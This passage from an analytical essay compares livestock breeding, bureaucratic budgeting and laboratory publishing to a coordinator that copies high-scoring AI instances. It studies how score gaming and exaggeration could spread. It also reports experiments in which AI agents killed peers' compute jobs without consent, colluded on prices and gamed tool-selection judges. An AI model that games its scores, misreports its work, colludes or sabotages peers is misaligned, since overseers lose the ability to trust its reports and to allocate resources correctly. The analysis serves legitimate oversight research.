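Breeders can't reliably detect such a link by watching their animals, because the correlation they observe mixes inheritance with environment. In the dairy example, inheritance contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the observed correlation between milk yield and days to pregnancy. If good care both raises yields and helps cows conceive, the environmental correlation might be −0.2, which contributes about −0.17 after similar weighting and brings the total to about −0.12. The best milkers would then conceive slightly sooner than the rest, even though breeding from them delays conception in their daughters.

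A coordinator could make the same mistake. Its high scorers may have received clear instructions, which raised their scores and also made their reports more accurate. A survey would then show that high scorers are honest, even if the habits their copies inherit make dishonesty more likely.

### Milk and fertility

Average milk yields in the Netherlands rose by 79% between 1950 and 1996, from 4,029 to 7,220 kg per lactation, according to figures that Rauw and colleagues collected. Selection caused only part of this increase, since feed and management improved too.

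High-yielding cows draw on body reserves to produce some of their milk. Early in lactation they use more energy than they eat, and the shortfall is usually worst in the first two weeks. In one study, cows first ovulated an average of ten days after the shortfall peaked. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* argues that such side effects arise from limited resources. When an animal can't take in more, further gains in one function take resources from another. This involves no deception, and the extra milk is real. But a farmer also needs the cow to calve again, and a score that counts only milk leaves this out.

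To separate selection from farm management, researchers kept selected and unselected cows side by side. Rauw and colleagues list four such comparisons:

| Observations | Milk yield, selected and unselected | Fertility of the selected cows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,056 Jerseys | 6,594 and 5,528 kg, first lactation | 110 days to pregnancy instead of 99 |
| 20 Holsteins | 10,814 and 6,912 kg, 305 days | First heat after 66 days instead of 43, but ovulation at about the same time |
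| 625 Holsteins | 9,100 and 6,883 kg, 305 days | No significant difference in the trend in days to pregnancy |
| 187 Holsteins | 5,454 and 4,944 kg, 26 weeks | No significant difference in time to first heat or number of inseminations |

So two found that reproduction suffered and two didn't, and the largest delay came from only 20 cows. Ordinary farm records are more consistent. Five analyses of cows in their first lactation estimated the genetic correlation between milk yield and days to pregnancy at 0.37 to 0.68. These estimates have problems too, because farmers may inseminate high-yielding cows later, give them more chances to conceive and cull fewer of them.

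High yield is rarely associated with poor fertility in data from before 1970, but the association becomes more common after 1975. That would fit an extremal effect, since yields had moved outside their former range, but changes in how farmers managed their herds could also explain it.

Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch knowledge service for agriculture, uses dairy cow fertility as an example of corrective breeding. The fertility problem became apparent around 2000, and breeders then shifted much of their attention from milk to health and reproduction. Genomic selection, which estimates from DNA what an animal will pass on, arrived around 2010 and made it easier to improve several traits together.

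Breeders usually make such a correction with a *selection index*, a single score that adds up several traits, each with its own weight. In the dairy example, the breeder could penalize slow conception just enough to stop fertility from declining. If the breeder knew every animal's genetic merit exactly, this would reduce the gain in milk by about 13%. With only one milk record and one fertility record per cow, it would reduce the gain by about 56%. A cow's own fertility record is such a poor guide to her genes that the breeder has to give it a heavy weight, and much of the selection then favors cows whose records were good by luck.

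A coordinator that added honesty to its score would face the same tradeoff. If it could measure honesty well, it would lose little useful work by selecting for it, but with a noisy audit it could lose a lot. It would also have to think to include honesty, because an index protects only the traits it includes.

### Hens in shared cages

Some traits raise one animal's output at its neighbors' expense. Hens peck at each other's feathers, and in crowded cages this can lead to injury, death and cannibalism.

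Ellen and colleagues therefore split a hen's genetic value into its effect on its own output and its effect on each cage-mate's. In a cage of twelve, a hen whose genes add 10 eggs to its own output and take 2 from each of the other eleven has a total value of 10 − 22 = −12 eggs, but its own record includes only the 10. If enough of the best layers are like this and cage-mates are unrelated, selecting hens on their own records has negative accuracy. The accuracy can't be negative if cage-mates are clones, because a hen that lowers its cage-mates' output then has its own output lowered by them in the same way.

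*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a different selection rule, applied to a line of White Leghorns starting in 1982. Muir housed each family of hens with the same father in a shared cage, then kept or rejected the whole family for breeding. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement in survival by the third. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because the hens lived longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, while the daily laying rate rose by about 30%.

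Muir's unselected control hens lived in one-bird cages, so the fall in mortality could partly reflect changes in conditions over the years. A later comparison is more informative on this point. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, report what happened when researchers put three related lines in the same kind of twelve-bird cage:

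| Line | How breeders had selected it | Deaths by 58 weeks of age |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | For individual productivity in one-bird cages | 89% |
| Control | Not selected | 54% |
| Family-selected | By whole families in shared cages | 20% |

The commercial hens laid the most eggs in one-bird cages, but the family-selected hens laid the most in shared cages. All the birds had untrimmed beaks and full light. Egg farms trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking, so the 89% figure does not represent farm conditions.

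The commercial line in Muir and colleagues' comparison came from one-bird cages, where no hen could have been selected for bullying a neighbor. The line's aggression is better described as a side effect of selecting for eggs in conditions where aggression carried no penalty. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* gives a neater version of the story that does not fit this line. In that version, Muir also breeds from the best layer in each shared cage, and the result is a population of "psychopaths" whose egg production collapses.

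The closest test of individual selection in shared cages used quail. Researchers kept the birds in cages of sixteen and selected them for weight at 43 days. They used the same selection method throughout and varied only whether cage-mates came from the same half-sibling family or from the population at random. Selection produced no significant gain in weight when cage-mates were random. The response was about ten times larger when they were relatives, and deaths from fighting and cannibalism were 6.6% instead of 8.5%.

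Selection for production doesn't always make animals more aggressive. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites work in which selection for eggs led to more dominant, aggressive hens, but also a study in which poultry selected for body weight fought less. A coordinator couldn't assume in advance which way a side effect would go. But it could avoid the commercial breeders' situation by testing instances in teams if they will later work in teams, because scores from instances tested one at a time contain no information about how they treat each other.

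### Beetles selected for small populations

*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade kept flour beetles in separate groups. In one treatment he bred from the groups with the largest populations, and in another from those with the smallest. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small populations averaged 20.

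A group can stay small because its members lay fewer eggs, develop slowly or eat each other, and a head count doesn't distinguish between these causes. Wade didn't intend to breed for cannibalism, but it was more common where he had selected small groups and less common where he had selected large ones. If someone had wanted small, healthy populations, cannibalism would have been a way of gaming the count.

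Ellen and colleagues add that when Wade selected individual beetles for larger populations, the next generation's population was smaller. Selecting groups doesn't always make animals cooperative, though this result and the hens might suggest that it does. In the groups selected for small populations, a group's score improved when its members destroyed one another. Likewise, if a coordinator scored teams on how little compute they used, an instance could improve its team's score by sabotaging its teammates' projects.

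### The domestication objection

People have also bred dogs that are much gentler than wolves. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use domestication to challenge Hendrycks's claim that selection will tend to make AIs selfish. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but argue that which traits spread depends on what does the selecting, which those conditions don't specify. Blind selection usually favors selfish animals. Dog breeding meets the same three conditions, but breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and the dogs became meek. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AIs undergo selection in the broad sense, but his conclusions follow only from blind selection.

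Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when someone else controls its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. By this definition the coordinator's instances are domesticated, since only the coordinator can copy them. A more intelligent coordinator might help too. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to clumsy, unguided evolution when it could plan its own development.

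Boudry and Friederich are right that selection needn't produce selfishness when a chooser controls it. They write that in domestication "everything depends on the desires of the breeders," and they mention fighting dogs, whose breeders wanted aggression, as a reminder that domesticated animals can be dangerous. But results seem to depend on what breeders measure and act on, which may be much narrower than what they desire. Dogs became tame because breeders selected for tameness. Breeders also controlled the reproduction of the commercial hens, yet that line became more violent than its unselected relatives, even though an egg producer has no use for hens that kill each other. When Muir's criterion included survival in a shared cage, more peaceful hens followed within a few generations.

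Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that works out the selection criteria and hides its selfish motives. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so selection can't have made it selfish. That is a fair answer to the worry about hidden motives, but it doesn't address unintended gaming, which involves none.

Their other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that selection could be the cause only if deception built up over many generations without an effective response from the designers. They see no compelling reason to expect this. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same argument, notes that when a chatbot does something dangerous, its company rushes to correct it. Ofria's digital organisms are a partial counterexample, because they twice evolved ways around his test before he found a rule that worked. But Ofria could measure copying rates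 directly, and a coordinator that has only the inflated score as evidence might take much longer to notice a problem.

### Where livestock are a poor guide

Breeders see the whole animal, so they notice hens dying even if they don't measure mortality. A compute allocator that relies on progress reports may not notice a false one, because it can look exactly like a true one.

Breeders don't always change what they select for when they notice a problem. Rauw and colleagues describe how selection for body weight made male turkeys so heavy that they could no longer mate naturally. Breeders switched to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight. Beak trimming is a similar workaround. A coordinator that discovered widespread exaggeration might also decide that it would lose less by adding checks than by giving up a productive lineage.

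Livestock generations are slow, which gives breeders time to react. If a generation of cattle takes about five years, the Dutch milk figures cover roughly nine generations. A coordinator that copied its instances weekly would complete nine rounds in about two months. But it could keep exact snapshots of its early instances for comparison, while breeders have to maintain living control lines. One such line of chickens, dating from 1957, had 2.2% mortality by 42 days of age, compared with 9.7% in a commercial strain from 1991. The comparison is imperfect because the two lines came from different populations.

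Mating also reshuffles genes, so over several generations a breeder can often separate a good trait from a bad one that happened to occur in the same animal, unless a single gene causes both. Copying an AI instance preserves all its traits. If the instance that designs chips best also exaggerates, all its copies will exaggerate, even if the habit had nothing to do with its success. The coordinator would have to find the habit and remove it directly.

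The most important difference is that livestock can't understand how the breeder selects them. A hen doesn't know that egg counts decide which families survive, so it can't choose to lay more eggs in the week of the count or behave peacefully only while someone is watching. An AI instance that understands the allocation rule could do the equivalent of both. Breeding experiments can therefore show how selection produces unwanted traits without intent, but they can't set an upper limit on how much gaming a coordinator should expect.

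## How departments, firms and laboratories compete for budgets

Unlike hens, people who compete for a budget usually know the rule that divides it and can adapt their behavior to it. Economists have studied this competition inside governments and firms since the 1960s, and most of their models describe such deliberate adaptation. A more recent model of research laboratories describes selection. It more closely resembles the coordinator's population of AI instances because new laboratories in the model copy the methods of successful ones.

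### A bureau that maximizes its budget

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, power and reputation tend to grow with it. The bureau offers the legislature a set amount of output for a total budget, rather than selling its services one at a time, and the legislature accepts or rejects the whole offer. A bureau that knows how much the legislature values its work can therefore ask for a budget equal to the full value the legislature places on that output.

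Suppose a coordinator has a single proof-checking department and measures everything in units of compute. Checking the first proof is worth 15 units, checking each further proof is worth 0.1 less than the one before, and each check uses 10 units. After about 50 proofs, checking another is worth no more than the compute it uses, so 50 is the efficient number. Checking those 50 is worth about 625 units and uses 500, a gain of about 125.

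The department would instead offer to check 100 proofs for 1,000 units. Checking the hundredth proof is worth only about 5 units, but the whole package is worth about 1,000, so a coordinator that could only accept or reject it would have no reason to refuse. The department would then check twice the efficient number of proofs and use up the entire gain.

More generally, let the value of one more unit be *a* − *bQ* when output is *Q*, and let each unit cost *c*. Efficient output is (*a* − *c*) ÷ *b*, where value and cost are equal. The total value of *Q* units, which is also the largest budget the bureau can claim, is *aQ* − *bQ*² ÷ 2. The budget has to cover the cost, *cQ*, and the two are equal when

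*Q* = 2(*a* − *c*) ÷ *b*,

which is twice the efficient output.

The doubling holds only if *a* is no more than twice *c*. Otherwise extra output becomes worthless before the gain runs out. If the first proof were worth 30 units, the department would check 300 proofs, although 200 would be efficient. Its budget would be 4,500 units and its necessary costs only 3,000, so it could waste 1,500. Niskanen called this "fat" and pointed out that such a bureau has no incentive to find or reveal its lowest possible cost.

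In a 1971 book that developed the theory, Niskanen concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. This result depends on monopoly, and Niskanen expected a bureau with strong competitors to be fairly efficient. A coordinator with thousands of interchangeable instances can choose among many competitors. The model fits better where only one lineage can do a job and the coordinator doesn't know how much compute the job should take.

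### Doubts about what officials want

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger replied in 1974 that a manager may care less about the total budget than about what is left after necessary costs. This slack can pay for extra staff, nicer offices or pet projects. In the first proof-checking example, a department that wanted only slack would check 50 proofs, the efficient number, claim 625 units for them and keep the spare 125. A coordinator that looked only at the number of proofs would find nothing wrong. *niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, a set of notes on Niskanen's later work, reports that he came to a similar view, in which officials' aims depend on the gap between the budget and the cost of the output.

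Miller and Moe's *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* models a legislature that can bargain rather than only accept or refuse. Under those conditions, a bureau that wants the largest budget doesn't necessarily produce too much, and competition doesn't necessarily improve matters. A coordinator could probably bargain harder than a legislature, because it could refuse an offer, run the same work on a small scale and measure how much compute it uses.

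Patrick Dunleavy questioned whether senior officials try to maximize their budgets. In his *bureau-shaping* model, they would rather do interesting work in small, elite offices close to power than run large departments where much can go wrong. They may gladly pass routine work and its budget to other agencies or contractors.

André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected tests of Niskanen's theory in a 1991 volume, and the results were mixed. Officials commonly ask for more money, but there is much weaker evidence that larger budgets bring them better pay or careers, or that their requests explain the size of government.

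These doubts about motive matter less for the coordinator's AI instances. In government, the link between a department's growth and its officials' rewards is uncertain, and an official with modest ambitions can keep the same job for thirty years. The coordinator's allocation rule, however, rewards instances for growth. If winning more compute also brings more copies, lineages that ask for little will become rare, even if most instances had modest aims at the start.

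### Lobbying, neglected tasks and holding back

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied *influence activities*, the time employees spend trying to sway decisions about their own pay, promotion or resources. Suppose a coordinator will give 40 spare hours of compute to one of two equally good instances, and each can spend 10 hours writing a case for itself. If neither does, each has an even chance, worth 20 hours on average. If only one does, it wins and gains 30 hours after subtracting the time it spent, while the other gets nothing. If both do, the chances are even again, but each has spent 10 hours and gains only 10 on average. Each instance does better by writing a case whatever the other does, so both write one and together use up 20 hours, half the compute being allocated.

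This can happen even if both instances are honest and the coordinator isn't gullible. If one instance were better than the other, their cases might contain information worth the 20 hours. But listening takes time, and an organization may do better to settle some questions without hearing from those who stand to gain. Niskanen likewise expected bureaus to spend a significant part of their time promoting themselves.

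In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs that involve several tasks. Suppose an AI instance that checks proofs has 40 hours a week to divide between finding errors, which the coordinator counts, and explaining how to fix them, which it doesn't. The first 20 hours on either task produce 100 units of useful work, and the next 20 produce only 40, because the instance handles the easy cases first. An even split produces 200 units. If the instance gets compute only for the errors it finds, it will spend all 40 hours finding them and produce 140 units. Compared with an even split, its score is 40% higher and its useful work is 30% lower, although every error it reports is real.

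Adding more measures may not solve this. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) summarizes the 1991 model as showing that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will produce results free of significant distortion. If much of a job can't be measured, an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the measurable part.

Soviet planners tended to base a factory's next target on its last result, so a manager who expected to stay had a reason to hold back output. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Alec Nove's observation that a wise director would fulfill 105% of the plan but never 125%.

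Martin Weitzman later modeled the ratchet formally. As a simple example, suppose a factory has a target of 100 machines and could make 125. The manager earns one ruble for each machine above the target, and each year's output becomes the next year's target. A manager who makes 125 every year earns 25 rubles in the first year and nothing afterwards. One who makes 105, then 110, 115, 120 and 125, earns 5 rubles a year. Over the five years, both earn 25 rubles, but the second makes 50 fewer machines.

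The Soviet manager held back through foresight, but selection could produce the same behavior without it. Suppose that each week the coordinator copied every instance that had beaten its own result from the week before and kept the others running uncopied. After five weeks, a lineage that improved its output by 25% in five small steps would have 32 running instances, while one that made the whole improvement in the first week would have two. Holding back would bring no advantage under a different allocation rule. If the coordinator instead gave each instance a number of places equal to its output divided by its output the week before, both lineages would grow by 25% over the five weeks.

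### Ambulance response times in England

From 1996, ambulance services in England had a target of reaching 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Few met it until 2002, when the government began to rate them publicly with zero to three stars. Chief executives could lose their jobs over a zero rating. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that the number of services meeting the target rose from 3 of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05.

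Some of this improvement was false. In accurate records, the number of responses declines gradually from one minute to the next. Health inspectors found that some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few responses just after it. This strongly implied that staff had changed times slightly above the limit to times just within it. Bevan and Hood report that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Services also decided themselves which emergencies counted as potentially life-threatening, and the share they classified this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

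Much of the improvement was probably real, though. The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Wales had the same target but no star ratings, and its ambulances continued to reach fewer than 60% of these patients in time. But the estimate covers only the altered times, and Bevan and Hamblin are more troubled by the loose definitions of a life-threatening call and of when the clock started and stopped.

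The results also fit Holmström and Milgrom's account of neglected tasks. The ratings gave no credit for reaching less urgent cases within eight minutes, and only one service met that standard in each of the five years. Even for urgent cases, the rule rewarded response time, not the outcome. A common view among staff was that a crew that arrived one second late and saved the patient had failed.

The gaming continued after inspectors discovered it. They had identified the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but auditors later found that its control room staff had changed nearly 600 urgent response times between April 2005 and July 2006. By then the service had changed leaders at least twice. Bevan and Hood note that much of the data came from the organizations the government was rating, and that nobody audited it systematically. They add that a suspicious reader might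 think the government preferred not to look, because it wanted good figures too.

A singleton's coordinator answers to nobody, so it would have less reason to ignore inflated scores. But if it appointed other instances as judges and scored them on how well their teams did, those judges would be in much the same position as the government.

According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, a later national review changed the limit to seven minutes and based it on when the right vehicle arrived. That closes one gap between the measure and the goal, since a crew that can't treat the patient would no longer meet the target.

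### How careless methods spread among laboratories

The ambulance services changed their conduct without anyone copying the successful ones. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes a model in which change comes entirely from copying. All 100 laboratories in the model are honest. New laboratories copy the methods of successful old ones, as when a professor's students start their own research groups. Success depends mostly on how much a laboratory publishes.

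One in ten of the new hypotheses that laboratories test is true. In the main version, a laboratory recognizes a true hypothesis 80% of the time, which is its *power*. It also mistakes some false hypotheses for true ones. Effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, reduces these mistakes but slows the laboratory down:

chance of starting a study = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

false positive rate = power ÷ (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

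In the model, journals publish new findings only if they are positive. After each time step, one of the older laboratories closes and a new one replaces it. The new laboratory's parent is the one with the best record among ten laboratories drawn at random. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, with an occasional small change.

All laboratories start with an effort of 75. The formulas give the following results for that level and for the minimum:

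| | Effort of 75 | Effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in each time step | 63% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| True findings published per 100 time steps | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published per 100 time steps | 3 | 60 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much, so its methods spread. In the simulations, average effort fell to a low level and false findings came to dominate the literature. When Smaldino and McElreath instead fixed effort and let power evolve, laboratories ended up declaring every hypothesis true.

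In the table, the careless laboratory also publishes more true findings, because it works faster and the model holds its power constant. The harm comes from the 60 false findings mixed in with the 8 true ones. For a coordinator, the loss of usefulness from careless reports would similarly depend on the effort needed to tell good reports from bad.

Smaldino and McElreath then had laboratories spend some of their time repeating published studies. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still fell to its lowest level, though more slowly when half of all studies were replications.

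This happened because new laboratories copied the ones with the best records, which are a poor guide to the average. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better on average than careless ones, but the best records belonged to careless laboratories that were lucky enough not to be caught.

The same thing could happen to a coordinator. Suppose honest instances always score 1.0, while exaggerators score 1.2 but drop to zero if the coordinator catches them, which it does 30% of the time. Exaggerators average 0.84, so their share of the population would shrink if the coordinator allocated places in proportion to scores. If it instead filled each place by drawing ten instances at random and copying the one with the highest score, exaggerators would grow from 1% of the population to almost 7% in a single round. Copying only the top performers can therefore spread gaming even when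 penalties bring its average score below that of honest instances.

Evidence that selection has worsened real science is less clear. Smaldino and McElreath compiled 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite decades of advice to use larger samples. Selection for publishable results could explain that, but so could researchers deliberately choosing small studies. Eisner (2018), in *Reproducibility of science*, cites a model in which researchers deliberately run small studies to maximize their careers, and half of their published conclusions are wrong. Smaldino and McElreath think both explanations probably contribute. Their survey doesn't measure whether careless laboratories leave more successors.

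### Later work on the laboratory model

Other researchers have rebuilt the model and got the same decline, including Barnett, Zardo and Graves in *Randomly auditing research labs* (2018). *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) also reports a programming error in the original simulation, which meant that a laboratory's inherited tendency to replicate other work had no effect on what it did. With the error corrected, replications rose to nearly 100% of research, because journals in the model accepted every replication, and then fell again.

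Effort still declined, because a hasty replication earned as much as a careful one. A coordinator that rewarded AI instances for checking each other's work might also get many hasty checks.

*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) changed a more important assumption of the original model, that effort makes a laboratory more accurate but never helps it publish. In reality, careful reading and theory can help researchers pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true, and true hypotheses produce more positive results. In one simulation, hypotheses had a 1% chance of being true with minimum effort and up to a 25% chance with more. Effort rose, and false positives became rare.

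Careless methods still took over if every laboratory could get the 25% hypotheses without effort, so good hypotheses alone didn't protect careful methods. Careful laboratories survived because their effort gave them a publishing advantage over careless ones.

Even then, careless science remained a stable outcome. Populations that started careful enough stayed careful, while those that started below a certain level got steadily worse. In one version, good science also required that the most careful methods could cut the false positive rate to 8% or less.

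Whether gaming spreads under a coordinator should similarly depend on whether careful work raises scores. A chip designer that tests its ideas thoroughly may choose better designs and so score higher. Care does little to raise scores in work that is hard to check, such as predicting which research will matter in twenty years.

*Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) models laboratories that need grants to do research, but new laboratories copy their methods from those that have published the most, regardless of how grants are awarded. In the long run, awarding grants at random does no better than awarding them to the most productive laboratories. Awarding them to the most rigorous works much better, though the model assumes that funders can measure rigor. Similarly, a coordinator that gave every instance the same compute would still spread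 gaming if it kept copying the high scorers.

### How far the comparison holds for AI instances

The coordinator's population of AI instances is more like the laboratories in the model than like a government department, but copying an AI is faster and more exact than training a student.

| | Departments and firms | Laboratories | Copied AI instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| How gaming spreads | People learn what the budget rule rewards | New laboratories take over the methods of successful ones | The coordinator copies high scorers |
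| What a successor receives | Rules and habits that new staff can change | Some of a mentor's methods | Potentially all of an instance's memory, instructions and tools |
| Length of a round | Often a budget year | Years or decades | A week in the example |
| What restrains gaming | Careers, norms and other job offers | The same, plus curiosity and the respect of peers | Training, and any checks the coordinator adds |

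The difference between adaptation and selection matters most when the allocator corrects a bad rule. Ambulance staff who altered times to meet a target could stop if the target were dropped. In a population of copied AI instances, the honest lineages may have died out by then, and a better rule wouldn't bring them back unless the coordinator had saved copies. The remaining instances might still adapt to the new rule as people do, if they understood it.

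People also have reasons to behave well that a budget rule doesn't supply. A scientist caught publishing careless work may suffer for it for the rest of their career, while an AI instance that exaggerates may already have been copied by the time anyone notices. Smaldino and McElreath credit such influences, including the quality of the work and the esteem of peers, with keeping much of real science sound. Bevan and Hood give the example of St George's hospital trust in London, which twice drew attention to bad runs in its own heart and lung transplant program in 2000 and suspended the operations itself. Training could make an AI instance just as candid, but if disclosure lowered its score, it would leave fewer copies than instances that kept quiet.

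Employers who need skilled staff also have a reason not to demand falsified records, because employees who object can take another job. Those departures can make the problem worse, since the people who leave may be the most honest ones. An AI instance has no other employer to go to, so it could refuse to exaggerate but couldn't avoid the effect on its score.

The comparison may overstate the danger in one respect. Officials and managers already want money, status and security when they start their jobs, and the economic models assume this. An AI instance has no salary or pension to protect and may start out indifferent to how much compute it gets. Deliberate gaming could then be rarer at first than it is among people, giving the coordinator more time to find the flaws in its scoring before many lineages exploit them.

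## Evidence from current AI models and agent teams

Experiments with current language models can show whether AI instances start out indifferent to how they are doing. They can also show how well an AI judges the instances' work. Most of these experiments cover only one or two steps of the argument, and many had a different purpose.

### Teams with a lead agent

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had 1,000 agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic told a lead agent to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, and finished in 28.7 hours.

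The lead did only part of a coordinator's job. It handed out work, but an automatic grader checked the proofs. The agents wrote them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Anthropic also fixed the team's size in advance, so a successful helper didn't get more copies.

A proof checker is about as hard to game as Avida's strict test of logical operations, but lines of code would again have been a poor score. Anthropic's previous proof of the theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the new one was a seventh as long. (The new team did have a head start, since Anthropic gave it 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.)

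Lean also can't check whether a statement is worth proving, so a helper in the earlier run could have proved a hundred trivial statements, passed every check, and contributed nothing to the main proof. According to Anthropic, the agents in that run wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's, while humans wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities.

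The experiment shows that close inspection of a large team is practical. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. But these were safety checks, so a helper that spent all day on a pointless lemma would probably have passed them.

### Sharing a compute budget that is too small

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether a central allocator makes better use of scarce compute. In each of 25 scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared budget too small to run them all. Either one coordinator acted for all the researchers, or each had a separate agent. The table gives the average value of the completed jobs, as a percentage of the best possible result, for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

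| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all researchers | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could message each other | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that couldn't communicate | 7% | 2% |

Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When instructed to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead beat the single coordinator in the scenarios with four or eight researchers.

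Part of the benefit seems to come from knowing what matters most. In another set of tests, four agents each tried to get a code fix into a software release, but there wasn't time for all the fixes. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, while a coordinator achieved 92%. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's priorities and added a lead that dropped the least important fix, the team reached 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead.

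These results are a good reason to want a coordinator, but they don't show how it would cope with agents that try to game it. In the compute tests, the researchers' requests used deadlines and consequences to show how important their jobs really were, and no agent got extra copies for making a job sound urgent.

OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen took compute from their peers by killing or shrinking another agent's job without its consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually produced more total value than episodes of the same scenario without it, perhaps because the compute went to more important jobs. A coordinator that copied the agents from the best teams might therefore have spread this behavior. This would not obviously have been a mistake, even though the behavior looks like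 undermining rivals.

### How alike the copies are

The differences in interference were between models, and a coordinator that copies a single AI has less variation to select from. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents running the same model gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ more because they will have different backgrounds.

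Similarity among instances slows selection, but their scores can still be inaccurate. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Instances competing for compute might inflate their scores together in a similar way. If all 10,000 instances exaggerated by the same amount, selection couldn't favor exaggeration, but every score would be too high.

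Agents that start identical can diverge as they work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents shared a forum, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. The agents built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of flaws. Copies could inherit such differences through memory and saved tools.

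This team, using the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, or about 10 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Agents that worked separately found 21, or about 3 per million. But Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in the core parts of the projects, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside those parts. Within the core parts, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token.

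The team had been free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. The flaws were real, so this wasn't gaming. But a coordinator that compared only the totals would have concluded that the team's agents were three times as productive, when much of the difference came from where they were allowed to search. If it had copied them into jobs without that freedom, the copies would have been less productive than it expected.

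### What sways an AI judge

The argument's fourth step, that the score is an imperfect measure of usefulness, has the most direct support. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) examines how language models choose between software tools from their written descriptions. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as much as tools with the original descriptions.

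If a coordinator were that easy to sway, a type of instance with a tenfold advantage would grow from 1% of the population to about half in two rounds. However, the models in the study saw only the descriptions, but a coordinator would also have records of past work. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be harder to sway.

The order in which a judge receives proposals can also affect its choice. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, AI agents chose between offers from businesses such as restaurants and contractors, and tended to favor the first offer they received. A coordinator with this bias would reward instances that report early, and a habit of rushing could spread. If it read the reports in random order, the bias would only add noise to the scores, because an instance's place in the order wouldn't pass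 to its copies.

AI judges can also prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognize their own text with some accuracy, and that models that were better at this had a stronger preference for their own text. This preference wouldn't favor any one instance if they were all fresh copies of the coordinator's own model. But after lineages had developed different weights or memories, the coordinator might favor those that still wrote the way it does.

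A coordinator would also have to deal with false reports. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied some of the time, and the agent was not warned. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

That is encouraging for a capable coordinator, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Instances that do different jobs produce fewer such contradictions. For example, a chip designer's false report might not conflict with anything until someone builds the chip.

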